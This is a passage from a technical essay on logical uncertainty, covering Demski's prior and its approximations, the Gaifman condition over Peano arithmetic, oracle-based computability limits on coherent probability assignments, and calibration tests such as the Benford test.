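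With the full grammar, the process almost surely builds a completion. At every point, at least one of φ and ¬φ is consistent with the sentences kept so far, and each has a fixed positive chance of being drawn next. With probability 1, the process therefore eventually keeps one of them, and it never keeps both. So P is a probability measure over completions and, by Gaifman's result, it is coherent. Demski proves coherence by checking each rule of probability separately.

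Non-dogmatism follows from the chance that a sentence is drawn first. Let g(φ) be the probability that the grammar produces φ in a single draw. The first sentence drawn is φ with probability g(φ), and the process keeps it if PA does not refute it. So if PA does not refute φ, P(φ) is at least g(φ), which is positive. If PA does not prove φ, the same argument applies to ¬φ, so P(φ) is at most 1 − g(¬φ), which is less than 1. In the small example, ¬Con2 has weight 0.05 and ends up with probability 0.40.

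In *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, Hahn (2013) gives each sentence a weight of 2^−length. A consistent sentence 100 symbols long then has probability at least about 2^−100, wherever it would appear in a list of sentences.

### How a growing proof search approximates the draws

A program can carry out every step of this process except the test for contradictions, so Demski's approximation limits the test to t steps in round t. The algorithm starts each round with an empty list and draws sentences to add to it. After each draw, it runs the test and removes the latest sentence if it finds a contradiction. The round ends when the list contains φ or ¬φ. The estimate of P(φ) is the share of rounds that end with φ.

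The printed code has a small error. It tests whether the last sentence drawn was φ, so it would count a φ that it had just removed. It should test whether φ is in the list, which is the test Demski describes in words.

The estimates converge because every contradiction has a proof of finite length. Suppose that, on one infinite sequence of draws, the ideal process settles φ after 40 draws and has discarded 12 sentences by then. Each discard corresponds to a proof of a contradiction. Once the time limit is long enough to find all 12 proofs, the approximation treats the first 40 draws exactly as the ideal process does, since it can never find a contradiction among consistent sentences. As the time limit rises, the share of possible sequences on which the approximation matches the ideal process until φ is settled approaches 1. An algorithm can replace the random draws by going through the possible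 sequences and adding up their probabilities, which makes P limit-computable in the strict sense.

Longer searches can overturn early decisions. Suppose the first two draws are "R prints 0" and "R prints 1", where R is again the program that prints 1 after a billion steps. With a short time limit, the algorithm keeps "R prints 0" and discards "R prints 1". With a long one, it discards "R prints 0" and has to restore "R prints 1", which it had rejected only because it had kept "R prints 0". Demski's algorithm does this by starting each round from scratch.

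Demski's prior is exactly as hard to compute as the halting problem. A halting oracle can compute the prior, because it can compute anything that is limit-computable. Conversely, the previous section showed that a coherent and non-dogmatic assignment can be used to solve the halting problem.

### Drawing programs instead of sentences

The lower bound g(φ) applies to single sentences and to finite lists, because a finite list can be written as one conjunction. It doesn't guarantee a positive probability that every sentence in an infinite list is true. PA has infinitely many axioms, including one induction axiom for every formula. If the process starts from pure logic in the language of arithmetic, the bound for the conjunction of PA's first n axioms shrinks towards 0 as n grows.

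Garrabrant and colleagues solve this in *Inductive Coherence* by drawing programs at random. They feed random bits to a universal program and read its output as a list of sentences, which may be infinite. They keep the whole list if it is consistent with everything kept so far, and otherwise discard it and draw again. Some programs print a single sentence and stop, so the earlier arguments for coherence and non-dogmatism still work.

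Suppose the bit string w encodes a program that lists the axioms of a consistent theory. The first draw begins with w with probability 2^−|w|, where |w| is the number of bits in w, so the entire theory has at least that probability. If 500 bits are enough to encode a program that lists the axioms of PA, a reasoner who starts from pure logic gives all of PA together a probability of at least 2^−500. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, a later forum post, treats this as the main advance over Demski's original.

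The approximation now has more to revise, because a program may print a million harmless sentences before one that contradicts the rest, and the algorithm must then discard them all. At stage n, Garrabrant and colleagues draw 2^n strings of 2^n bits each, run the universal program on each string for 2^n steps, and look for contradictions with proofs of length up to 2^n. They also reject a set of sentences if, for some φ, the search finds a contradiction both when φ is added to the set and when ¬φ is added. Without this rule, an undetected contradiction in the set could leave the algorithm unable to accept either φ or ¬φ. As n grows, the chance that φ survives stage n converges to its probability under the ideal process.

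*Why the Modified Demski Prior Is Better Than the Original* explains how drawing a program T differs from having Demski's process draw the sentence "everything T prints is true", in a language that can express it. Suppose that T prints only theorems. Demski's process may first draw "T prints at least one falsehood". This sentence can be consistent even though it is false, because in a non-standard model the falsehood may appear at a step later than every ordinary number. The process must then discard "everything T prints is true". When programs are drawn instead, one can exclude T only by contradicting some finite number of the sentences T actually prints. Since these are all theorems, no consistent list of sentences contradicts them.

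Both priors give each of T's outputs probability 1 in the limit, but their approximations differ. Once the program-drawing version has drawn T, it can accept T's outputs before it finds their proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues rely on this to prove inductive coherence, a property that constrains the estimates before they converge.

### Two objections from prediction

Hahn's note reports an objection by Paul Christiano to Demski's prior. Suppose the axioms imply nothing about 10^100 sentences φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, and the reasoner learns that exactly 90% of them are true. If it has no other information, it should assign each sentence a probability of about 0.9.

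Hahn works out what Demski's process does when it starts with this statistical sentence. For each i, the process is as likely to draw φ(i) first as ¬φ(i), so it in effect decides each sentence by a fair coin toss. After about 2 · 10^99 tosses, 10^99 of the sentences are false, which is as many as the statistical sentence allows, so the 8 · 10^99 still undecided must all be true. If the process reached the sentences in random order, each would have probability 0.9. But it tends to reach short sentences first, so φ(0) gets a probability of about 0.5, as does φ(c) for any number c with a short definition, such as the last hundred digits of some enormous power.

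The reasoner would thus accept even odds on any example that is easy to name, while knowing that 90% of the examples are true. More computing time does not fix this, because the flaw is in the limit itself. The idea Hahn found most promising was to learn instead that a φ(i) drawn with the process's own weights is true with probability 90%. The language would then have to include the weights.

The other objection compares these priors with Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method for predicting sequences of bits. It feeds random bits to a universal program and keeps the runs whose output matches the sequence so far. When the sequence comes from a biased coin, the method's predictions approach the coin's bias. Demski considered a relative of this method in which programs may print the bits in any order. He conjectured that his prior and this relative each need at most a constant multiple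 of the evidence the other needs to reach a conclusion.

The objection is that the program-drawing prior would fail to learn the coin's bias. Suppose the coin lands 1 in 30% of tosses. Programs that guess every toss keep losing weight because most of them are sometimes wrong. Even those that guess with the right frequencies lose about 0.88 bits per toss, so after 1,000 tosses their weight has fallen by a factor of about 2^881. A program that makes no guesses until toss 1,001 loses nothing on the earlier tosses and needs only perhaps twenty bits to specify the number 1,001. Programs that start late soon hold nearly all the weight, and their guesses don't reflect the earlier tosses.

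The original argument was only a proof sketch, and its author acknowledged that programs that guess some of the tosses might still rescue the prediction. The author later found a more basic mistake, and *Modified Demski Prior Problem Revision* concedes that the argument "does not work as stated". The argument works if each observed toss becomes an axiom before the drawing starts, but it fails if the reasoner updates in the usual Bayesian way, by dividing one probability by another. In that case, a run with a late starter must get the first 1,000 tosses right through its other draws, so it loses about as much weight as the other runs have.

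The four-sentence example shows that the two kinds of update differ. If Con is an axiom from the start, Con2 competes only with ¬Con2 and gets 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. The Bayesian ratio P(Con2)/P(Con) is 0.60/0.7875, or about 0.76, because it includes the runs that drew Con2 before Con. The distinction also affects Christiano's objection, because a Bayesian ratio would count runs that reach 90% by drawing a rule, such as "φ(n) is false exactly when n ends in 3". Hahn does not calculate how much these runs contribute.

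The Solomonoff objection therefore fails for coin tosses. It may still apply to sequences that already follow from the axioms, like the digits of π, the case where its author first encountered the problem. The ideal prior gives every true statement about these digits probability 1, so conditioning on such a statement changes nothing. As the search finds more digits, the set of programs that the approximation discards changes, which looks more like adding axioms than conditioning. The objection's author thought this case would need a different set-up and did not work it out.

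### Why the convergence has no computable rate

All these algorithms eventually come close to the right probability for each sentence. None of them can come with a general guarantee of when.

If an algorithm's estimates P_n converge to a coherent P∞, no computable function m can guarantee that, for every sentence φ, the estimate stays within 0.49 of P∞(φ) from stage m(φ) onward. If such an m existed, one could compute m(φ), run the algorithm up to that stage and return its estimate. This would give an algorithm that is within 0.49 of a coherent assignment on every sentence, which the previous section showed is impossible. A computable bound for every precision would be an even stronger guarantee, since it would make P∞ itself computable.

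For any proposed m, one can construct a sentence on which it fails. The construction changes the program D from the previous section so that it responds to the estimate for its sentence G at stage m(G) instead of to a final answer. That estimate is then wrong by at least 1/2, for the same reason as before. The construction works whether m(φ) is the length of φ or a tower of exponentials as high as φ is long.

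The proof covers every algorithm with a coherent limit. Let W(L) be the first stage from which the estimates for all sentences of at most L symbols stay within 0.49 of their limits. Then no computable function is an upper bound for W. We can still know bounds for individual sentences. For example, if we know that R takes a billion steps, we can work out when a given search will have settled "R prints 1".

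We can sometimes know the maximum number of times an algorithm will revise its output without knowing when the revisions will stop. The Lindenbaum construction reverses its choices for the first ten sentences at most 1,023 times. If it has made 400 reversals and then none for a century, it could still make anywhere from 0 to 623 more.

We can know in advance how long each sentence's probability will take to converge only if we require less of the limit. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes a variant of Demski's prior, the Eisenstat prior, which tests only for contradictions in propositional logic. A program can always complete that test, and it can compute a time by which the process will almost certainly have reached φ or ¬φ. The probabilities can therefore be computed to any precision, but they need not respect the logic of "for all" and "there is".

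The post argues that an easy test for contradictions would not be enough if the process drew programs that print infinite lists, because one would still have to know whether a program that has not yet printed φ will ever do so. Its author suspects that any prior that gives positive probability to an infinite list of sentences has the same problem.

### An uncomputable definition as a guide

Demski's prior is a top-down definition, but it is close to an algorithm because only one of its steps is uncomputable. Replacing that step with a bounded search gives a procedure that a computer can run, and the definition specifies how to correct the procedure when a longer search finds a contradiction. The assignment of Hutter and colleagues has no such approximation.

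The definition also affects the estimates before a proof is found. Demski points out that the approximation treats a theorem whose proof is too long to find the same way as an undecided sentence, giving it a probability based on how it fits with related sentences. For example, if the ten claims from "the 10^100th digit of π is 0" to "the 10^100th digit of π is 9" are equally long, and the search has already found the short proof that exactly one of them is true, nothing in the process favours any of them. Each therefore gets a probability of about 1/10.

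But that figure depends on the notation. In the language of PA, 7 is written as the seventh successor of 0, so the claim about 7 is longer than the claim about 0. If longer sentences get less weight, the approximation would favor the claim about 0 until it had computed the digit.

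## Can the probabilities learn universal statements from their instances?

A finite computation can determine any digit of π, but checking finitely many cases cannot prove Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is a sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed the conjecture for even numbers up to 4 · 10^18. If it is true, a program could go on confirming cases forever, and ideally the probability it assigns to the conjecture would approach 1.

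Any finite amount of such evidence can mislead. For every x that anyone has tested, the number of primes up to x is smaller than the logarithmic integral li(x), a standard estimate of that number. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the inequality fails infinitely often, and the first failure is probably near 1.4 · 10^316. An algorithm that tests every case will eventually reach any counterexample, and its confidence can then drop to 0, so growing confidence in a false statement of this kind is only a temporary mistake.

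The Gaifman condition turns this wish into a requirement on a single assignment P:

P(for all x, ψ(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(ψ(0) ∧ ψ(1) ∧ ... ∧ ψ(n)).

Let ψ(x) be "2x + 4 is a sum of two primes". PA proves each true instance by a short calculation. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, a coherent P therefore gives every finite conjunction of instances probability 1, and the Gaifman condition then gives the conjecture itself probability 1. If the conjecture is false, PA refutes it, and coherence alone gives it probability 0. For an algorithm with estimates P_n, the natural requirement is that the limit P∞ satisfy the Gaifman condition, but this does not specify how quickly the estimates rise.

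### Why coherence is not enough

A universal sentence implies each finite conjunction of its instances, so a coherent P never gives the sentence a probability above the limit on the right, but may give it a lower one. For example, Con states that no number is the code of a proof of a contradiction from PA. PA can prove this for each particular number by checking it, so every finite conjunction of instances has probability 1. Yet the coherent assignment in the earlier example gave Con only 0.9. The other 0.1 goes to completions that contain ¬Con, which hold only in non-standard models.

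*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* gives a simpler example, which uses only zero and the successor function. The structure consists of the ordinary numbers and a second chain of extra elements that runs endlessly in both directions. A predicate B holds of everything except one extra element. Every term in the language names an ordinary number, so every instance B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on is true, but "for all x, B(x)" is false. An assignment that puts all its weight on this structure gives the instances probability 1 and the universal sentence probability 0. The failure depends on which elements have names in the language. If the language could form the term "the only x that lacks B", the universal sentence would have a false instance.

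The ordinary rules of probability do not guarantee that the two sides are equal. A coherent assignment is a probability measure over completions, so the limit on the right equals the total weight of the completions that contain all the instances ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on. Some of these completions also contain "there is an x for which ψ(x) fails", and their weight is the difference between the two sides. The Gaifman condition holds if, for every formula ψ, such completions have weight 0.

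### Learning about the world when arithmetic is fixed

Gaifman and Snir exclude these completions by interpreting arithmetic in the standard model. Their possible worlds therefore differ only in empirical facts, such as whether toss n lands heads. In such a world, all tosses land heads exactly if toss 0 does, toss 1 does, and so on. Mercier and colleagues prove that the condition then follows from the other axioms of probability.

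Suppose an observer learns the results of the tosses one by one, or the truth values of any other list of sentences that together distinguish every two worlds. Gaifman and Snir prove that the probability of any hypothesis in the language, conditional on the first n results, tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false, except in a set of worlds whose total prior probability is 0. The hypothesis can have any number of quantifiers, so the theorem applies even to hypotheses that no finite record could prove or refute, such as "From some point on, every toss lands heads." They also prove that if two observers start with arithmetically definable priors that give probability 0 to the same sentences, the difference between their conditional probabilities almost surely tends to 0, uniformly over all hypotheses.

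The actual world can be in the probability-0 set of worlds that the theorem excludes. An observer who is certain that the coin is fair gives n heads in a row probability 2^−n, so by the Gaifman condition "every toss lands heads" has probability 0, and it still does after a million heads. But an observer who starts by giving a fair coin and a two-headed coin probability 1/2 each will give the two-headed coin probability 1024/1025 after ten heads. Gaifman and Snir call the theorem an "inner justification" because the guarantee holds with probability 1 according to the prior itself. They add that estimating how long the learning takes requires further assumptions.

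Tarski's theorem prevents any arithmetical formula from defining such a P on all sentences, so Gaifman and Snir change what "definable" means. They show that the values of P on elementary sentences, which combine claims like "toss 13 lands heads" without quantifiers, determine all its other values. They call P definable if an arithmetical formula defines it on the elementary sentences. For independent tosses of a coin with bias p, any particular record of k heads and m tails has probability p^k · (1 − p)^m. If p is computable, this assignment counts as computable, although no program could compute its values on all sentences.

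Mercier and colleagues object that elementary sentences contain no arithmetic except names for numbers, so the definition gives up the expressive language that motivated the framework. This objection is a little too harsh, because the probabilities of elementary sentences do fix the probability of a sentence like "every toss with a prime number lands heads". But they fix it only as a limit of computable numbers, and a further quantifier can require a limit of such limits. Gaifman and Snir prove that a definable assignment has to become more complex to give positive probability to consistent sentences in wider classes.

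The framework does not help with Goldbach's conjecture. Every assignment in the framework gives the conjecture probability 1 or 0 before any evidence, so the convergence theorem holds trivially for the conjecture.

### A prior that can confirm every universal hypothesis

Hutter and colleagues apply Gaifman's ideas to higher-order logic, which has quantifiers over properties and functions as well as objects. They want the probabilities to agree with what the reasoner already knows, support a consistent method of inference, and reduce to ordinary deduction when every probability is 0 or 1. They also want the probabilities to permit Bayesian induction and learning in the limit, and in particular to allow evidence to confirm universal hypotheses.

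The last wish leads to two conditions, as a short calculation shows. Because a universal sentence implies its instances, its probability given the first n of them is

P(for all x, φ(x)) / P(φ(t1) ∧ ... ∧ φ(tn)),

where t1, t2 and so on are the names in the language. This ratio tends to 1 exactly if the denominator falls to the value of the numerator and that value is positive. The Gaifman condition ensures that the denominator falls far enough.

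A separate condition has to keep the numerator above 0. Suppose an observer thinks every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of n heads in a row is then 1/(n + 1), which tends to 0, so "every toss lands heads" has probability 0. After a thousand heads, the observer expects another with probability 1001/1002 but still gives "every toss lands heads" probability 0. Hutter and colleagues exclude such priors with a condition named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that an event singled out in advance will not happen if its probability is 0.

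The strong Cournot condition requires positive probability for every sentence that is true in some interpretation, which is non-dogmatism for pure logic. The plain Cournot condition requires this only for sentences true in some "separating" interpretation. Roughly, an interpretation is separating if, whenever something in it has a property the language can express, some object named in the language has it too. The structure with the extra chain of elements is not separating, because the only thing that lacks B has no name. Hutter and colleagues prove that an assignment can confirm every universal hypothesis with a separating model if and only if it satisfies both the Gaifman condition and the plain Cournot condition.

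To prove that such assignments exist, Hutter and colleagues list all the sentences that have a separating model, choose one such model for each, and give the chosen models the weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and in general 1/(i(i + 1)), which add up to 1. Every sentence on the list gets at least the weight of its model. The Gaifman condition holds because all the weight lies on separating models. To extend a few given probabilities to all sentences, they choose the assignment that fits those probabilities and departs least from this prior, as measured by relative entropy.

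This construction is not an algorithm, because no program can tell which sentences belong on the list. Hutter and colleagues also describe a method that splits the weight sentence by sentence, like the one used earlier for decidable theories, but with an additional step. When a branch contains "not every x satisfies φ", the method must find a specific named counterexample that can be added to the branch. In arithmetic, a branch containing ¬Con would need a number that codes a contradiction. The branch must get no weight because no such number exists, but PA cannot prove that none exists.

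In some languages, the strong Cournot condition cannot be combined with the Gaifman condition. One example in the paper puts weight 1/2 on a model that is not separating and spreads the rest over a set of models that includes one for each satisfiable sentence. The resulting assignment satisfies the strong Cournot condition but violates the Gaifman condition. This example alone does not rule out another assignment that satisfies both.

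A sentence from another of their examples does exclude it. Suppose the language has a single name a and a predicate p. The sentence "a has p, and something lacks p" is true in a structure where a has p and a second, unnamed object lacks it, so the strong condition requires the sentence to have positive probability. But a is the only name available as a witness, so the Gaifman condition requires the sentence to have the same probability as "a has p, and a lacks p", which is 0.

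The same conflict arises over PA (a step derived here). PA does not refute ¬Con, so non-dogmatism requires P(¬Con) to be positive. But PA proves every instance of Con, so the Gaifman condition requires P(¬Con) to be 0. One can reply that ¬Con is false when the quantifiers range over the ordinary numbers, and so deserves probability 0, but this reply relies on knowledge that PA does not provide. The next theorem shows how much such knowledge the Gaifman condition requires.

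### Over arithmetic, only truth satisfies the condition

Mercier and colleagues prove (Theorem 3) that if P is coherent over PA and satisfies the Gaifman condition, then P assigns probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. The proof rewrites each sentence as an equivalent one with all its quantifiers at the front, then uses induction on the number of quantifiers.

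- **No quantifiers.** The sentence is a combination of equations such as 3 + 4 = 7. PA proves it if it is true and refutes it if it is false, so coherence gives it the right value.
- **A true sentence "for all x, ψ(x)".** Each instance ψ(k) is true and has one quantifier fewer, so it has probability 1. A finite conjunction of sentences with probability 1 also has probability 1. The limit in the Gaifman condition is therefore 1.
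- **A false sentence "for all x, ψ(x)".** Some instance ψ(k) is false and has probability 0. The universal sentence implies this instance, so it has probability 0 too.
- **A sentence "there is an x such that ψ(x)".** Its negation is equivalent to a universal sentence with the same number of quantifiers, so the previous two cases apply to the negation. The rule P(φ) = 1 − P(¬φ) then gives the right value.

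Only the second case uses the Gaifman condition. Without it, Con, for example, may have probability less than 1 even though all its instances have probability 1.

The printed version of the theorem needs two corrections. Its additivity clause has the product P(φ) · P(ψ) where it should have the sum. With the product, P(φ) · P(¬φ) would have to equal 1, so every sentence would have probability 1. The printed induction starts with Σ1 sentences and relies on PA proving all the true ones, which leaves out false Σ1 sentences that PA does not refute, such as ¬Con. The induction above covers them by starting with quantifier-free sentences.

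So P is the truth assignment, which by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic defines. Adding empirical predicates to the language doesn't help.

The theorem also affects priors that start without any axioms about numbers. The induction uses nothing from PA except simple calculations, which the seven axioms of Robinson's arithmetic can already carry out. Let Q again be the conjunction of these axioms, and suppose we carry out the existence proof of Hutter and colleagues for first-order sentences in the language of arithmetic. Q is true of the ordinary numbers, each of which has a name, so the resulting prior gives Q positive probability. Conditioning on Q preserves the Gaifman condition and makes the assignment coherent over Robinson's arithmetic, so P(φ ∧ Q)/P(Q) is 1 if φ is true of the ordinary numbers and 0 if it is false. Hence the prior itself is not arithmetically definable, since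 φ is true exactly if P(φ ∧ Q) is positive. (This application is derived here.)

Gaifman and Snir can accept this outcome, but Mercier and colleagues want probabilities that a reasoner can in some sense reach, so they give up the Gaifman condition. Their reason is persuasive if the uncertainty is about mathematics itself. An assignment that satisfies the condition gives the twin prime conjecture its truth value, as we would hope once all inquiry is complete. But it also gives sentences with a hundred alternating quantifiers their truth values, so no computable sequence of estimates converges to such an assignment.

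### Certainty about true Π1 sentences only

A natural compromise is to apply the Gaifman condition only when a finite check can settle each ψ(k), as in Goldbach's conjecture. The condition then requires exactly that every true Π1 sentence get probability 1. A program can meet this requirement in the limit by assigning probability 1 to each Π1 sentence until it finds a counterexample. The difficulty is meeting it while also assigning reasonable probabilities to other sentences.

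Will Sawin and Abram Demski discovered one obstacle at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in July 2013. Their abstract, which MIRI's *New report* made public in 2014, combines the requirement with "some plausible coherence properties". Under these assumptions, some short true Π2 sentences must have arbitrarily low limiting probabilities. The abstract does not list the properties. A proof that counts quantifiers, derived here, shows that four assumptions are enough:

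1. An algorithm computes estimates P_n(φ) that converge to P∞(φ) for every sentence φ.
2. Every true Π1 sentence has limiting probability 1.
3. If "for all y, θ(k, y)" has limiting probability 1 for some number k, then so does "there is an x such that for all y, θ(x, y)".
4. If a sentence has limiting probability 1, its negation has limiting probability 0.

The third and fourth assumptions are weak consequences of coherence, which need not hold in full.

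The first step is to show that every false Π2 sentence φ has limiting probability 0. The negation of φ is a true Σ2 sentence, "there is an x such that for all y, θ(x, y)". So for some number k, "for all y, θ(k, y)" is a true Π1 sentence and has probability 1. The negation of φ then has probability 1 by the third assumption, so φ has probability 0 by the fourth.

Suppose that every true Π2 sentence had positive limiting probability. A Π2 sentence φ would then be true exactly if P∞(φ) > 0, that is, if there are a positive rational ε and a stage N such that P_n(φ) > ε for all n > N. A program can check this inequality for any given values of n and ε, so the condition has the form "there is ... for all ...", and the set of true Π2 sentences would be Σ2.

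No Σ2 formula can pick out the true Π2 sentences, by the same reasoning as in Tarski's theorem. If one did, its negation would be Π2, so the self-referring sentence in Tarski's argument would be a Π2 sentence that is true if and only if it is not true. Some true Π2 sentence therefore has limiting probability 0.

One can also write such a sentence down. Let G be "for every positive rational ε and every N, there is a later stage n with P_n(G) < ε". This is a Π2 sentence, and its length is roughly that of the program that computes the estimates, plus a constant. If G were false, its estimates would stay above some positive ε from some stage on, so its limiting probability would be positive. But false Π2 sentences have limiting probability 0. So G is true, its estimates come arbitrarily close to 0 again and again, and since they converge, their limit is 0. (This sentence, too, is derived here.)

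A simple algorithm shows that the four assumptions are compatible. It handles sentences by their quantifiers:

| Form of the sentence | Initial probability | When the probability changes |
|---|---|---|
| Π1: "for all x" | 1 | to 0 if it finds a counterexample |
| Σ1: "there is an x" | 0 | to 1 if it finds an example |
| Π2: "for all x there is a y" | 0 | to 1 if it finds a proof in PA |
| Σ2: "there is an x such that for all y" | 1 | to 0 if it finds a refutation in PA |

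Suppose the twin prime conjecture is true but PA cannot prove it. Each time the algorithm finds a new pair of twin primes, it rejects the claim that there are none beyond the previous pair and assigns probability 1 to the claim that there are none beyond the new one. In the limit, "there are no twin primes beyond k" has probability 0 for every number k, but "there is a k beyond which there are no twin primes" keeps probability 1, so the algorithm never accepts the conjecture.

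This behaviour also undermines the original motivation for stopping at Π1. Each instance of the twin prime conjecture has the form "there is a pair of twin primes beyond x". If the conjecture is true, PA proves every instance, since it can verify a suitable pair. Every finite conjunction of instances then has probability 1 under any coherent assignment, just as with Goldbach's conjecture, so the argument that instances should bring belief to 1 is equally strong for both. The conjectures differ in that a search would eventually refute Goldbach's conjecture if it were false, whereas no search can show that twin primes have run out.

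### Full coherence excludes even this

The algorithm in the table is far from coherent. If two Σ2 sentences exclude each other and PA refutes neither, it gives both probability 1. No algorithm can fix this completely, because any P that is coherent over PA and limit-computable gives some true Π1 sentence a probability below 1. The proof, derived here, repeats the earlier argument from probabilities to a completion, but with a halting oracle.

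Suppose P is coherent and limit-computable, and gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1. A halting oracle can compute P and therefore, by that argument, can compute a completion T of PA. T contains every true Π1 sentence, because the negation of such a sentence has probability 0.

Let D* be a program that uses the halting oracle to find out whether T contains the sentence "D* prints 1". It prints 0 if T contains this sentence and 1 if it doesn't.

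D* makes only finitely many oracle queries before it prints. If the answer to a query is that a program halts, PA can prove this by simulating the program's run. If the answer is that a program never halts, it is a true Π1 sentence, so T contains it. PA and these answers together prove what D* prints. T is consistent and contains everything that follows from its members, so it must be correct about whether D* prints 1. But D* was constructed to make T wrong about this, so no such P exists.

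A variant of D* shows that any coherent limit-computable assignment P gives some true Π1 sentences arbitrarily low probability. The variant, E*, uses the oracle to estimate the probabilities under P of the hundred sentences "E* prints 1" to "E* prints 100", each to within 0.001, and prints the number with the lowest estimate. PA proves that E* prints at most one number, so the hundred probabilities add up to at most 1 and the lowest is at most 0.01. The sentence about the number that E* actually prints therefore has probability at most 0.012. Let C state that every program the oracle reported as non-halting never halts. C is a true Π1 sentence, and PA proves that C implies the sentence about what E* prints, so C also has probability at most 0.012. A similar program with more possible outputs can make this bound arbitrarily low.

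This applies to every construction with a coherent limit in the previous section. Non-dogmatic assignments, such as Demski's prior and logical inductors, already give the true Π1 sentence Con a probability below 1, since PA does not prove it. The new argument is needed for dogmatic assignments, such as the Lindenbaum construction with Con placed first in the list. That construction accepts Con, but it must reject some other true Π1 sentence.

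Sawin and Demski's result has content only if their coherence properties are weaker than full coherence over PA, as the four assumptions above are. If the properties amounted to full coherence, no limit-computable assignment would satisfy the result's assumptions, and any conclusion about Π2 sentences would follow trivially.

### What each quantifier costs

Some coherent assignment gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence, but computing it requires a stronger oracle. The second oracle determines whether a program halts, even if that program can use the ordinary halting oracle. A third oracle does the same for programs that can use the second, and so on.

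The second oracle makes it possible to apply the earlier method, which splits the weight sentence by sentence, to PA together with all true Π1 sentences. A sentence φ is inconsistent with this larger theory exactly if there is a Π1 sentence π such that π has no counterexample and PA proves that π implies ¬φ. This condition has the form "there is ... for all ...", so the second oracle can decide it. The resulting assignment is coherent and gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1. It also gives every true sentence positive probability, whatever its complexity, since no true sentence conflicts with the larger theory. The obstacle that Sawin and Demski found therefore does not arise with the second oracle.

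An algorithm without an oracle can reach these probabilities only through two nested limits. It computes estimates P_(m,n)(φ). For each fixed m, the estimates converge as n grows, and these limits converge to the probability of φ as m grows. Someone watching the estimates would have to wait forever to learn the limit for even one value of m.

The same two arguments extend the pattern to every number of alternating quantifiers (again derived here). An oracle program's output follows from finitely many true answers, and each stronger oracle gives answers with one more quantifier, so a program like D* can defeat any assignment that its own oracle computes. Conversely, the next oracle can carry out the consistency test.

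| A coherent P gives probability 1 to | Not enough to compute P | Enough for some such P |
|---|---|---|
| every theorem of PA | no oracle | the halting oracle |
| also every true Π1 sentence | the halting oracle | the second oracle |
| also every true Π2 sentence | the second oracle | the third oracle |
| every true sentence | any of these oracles | none of these oracles |

The rows correspond to larger and larger parts of the Gaifman condition. The second row covers statements like Goldbach's conjecture, whose instances one can check. The third covers statements like the twin prime conjecture, whose instances each contain a "there is". The last row is the full condition.

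Trial-and-error methods can do somewhat better if they need not give every sentence a limit. In *Logic and probabilistic systems*, Montagna, Simi and Sorbi (1996) constructed probability measures that evolve by trial and error and give limiting probability 1 to every true Σ2 sentence of arithmetic, and hence to every true Π1 sentence. Computable estimates that converge for every sentence cannot have a coherent limit of this kind, by the argument with D*. Either the probabilities of some sentences never converge, or the process needs more than a computable sequence of estimates.

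## What can be required of the probabilities before they converge?

Coherence in the limit allows arbitrary estimates until the algorithm finds a proof. For any computable function m, however fast it grows, one can alter the algorithm to give each sentence φ probability 0.99 before stage m(φ) without changing its limit.

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant et al.) considers requiring P_n to give probability 1 to every theorem with a proof of length n or less. This helps very little, because it does not constrain the probabilities of theorems with longer proofs.

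A stronger requirement has to constrain the estimates of sentences that the algorithm cannot yet decide. It can do this by constraining P_n(φ_n), the estimate at stage n of the nth sentence in an infinite list φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, .... If a program writes the sentences down quickly but their proofs get longer very fast, the algorithm has to estimate φ_n long before it can decide it. With a fast-growing m, the altered algorithm gives each φ_n probability 0.99 at stage n, so it fails any requirement that P_n(φ_n) approach some other value. Such a requirement still permits any finite number of bad estimates on each list.

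### Calibration, accuracy and additivity

Suppose PA decides every sentence on the list. Let p_n be the forecast P_n(φ_n), and let t_n be 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. The forecasts are calibrated on the list if, for every interval that contains p_n for infinitely many n, the average of t_n − p_n over the forecasts in that interval tends to 0. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, traces this definition to the statistician Philip Dawid.

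Calibration differs from accuracy, which one can measure by the average squared difference between forecast and truth value. It also differs from additivity, the part of coherence that requires the probabilities of a sentence and its negation to add up to 1. The table compares four ways of forecasting "n is even" and "n is odd" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

| Forecasts | Calibrated | Average squared error | Adds up to 1 |
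|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both, always | yes | 0.25 | yes |
| 0.9 for the true one, 0.1 for the false one | no | 0.01 | yes |
| 0.9 for "even" and 0.1 for "odd", always | no | 0.41 | yes |
| 0.5 for "even", and the correct 0 or 1 for "odd" | yes | 0.125 | no |

The constant forecast in the first row is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular n. The forecasts in the second row identify the true sentence every time, yet they are badly calibrated, because every sentence they assign 90% is true.

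A forecaster can also improve its calibration by cheating, as Garrabrant and colleagues note in *Logical Induction*. If it has given 80% to 100 sentences and only 70 of them are true, it can give 80% to another 50 that it has already proved. Then 120 of the 150 sentences, exactly 80%, are true.

These examples are possible because calibration groups sentences only by their forecasts. A stricter test would also group them by other features, such as whether n is even, and check the frequency of truth in each group. The constant forecast of 0.5 would fail that test.

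### The Benford test

For some lists, no feature that one can check quickly seems to help, and a constant forecast is the best available. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, build their test on such a list. It concerns the numbers 3 ↑^n 3, written in a notation for very fast growth:

- 3 ↑^1 k = 3^k
- 3 ↑^n 1 = 3
- 3 ↑^n k = 3 ↑^(n−1) (3 ↑^n (k−1))

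The first number on the list is 27 and the second is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit.

Every number of the form 3 ↑^n 3 is a power of 3, and the first digits of the powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law, which gives the first digit d a frequency of log10(1 + 1/d). For d = 1 this is log10(2), or about 0.301. Six of the first twenty powers, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, begin with a 1. A reasoner who has to quickly assign a probability to "the first digit of 3 ↑^n 3 is a 1" should therefore choose about 0.301.

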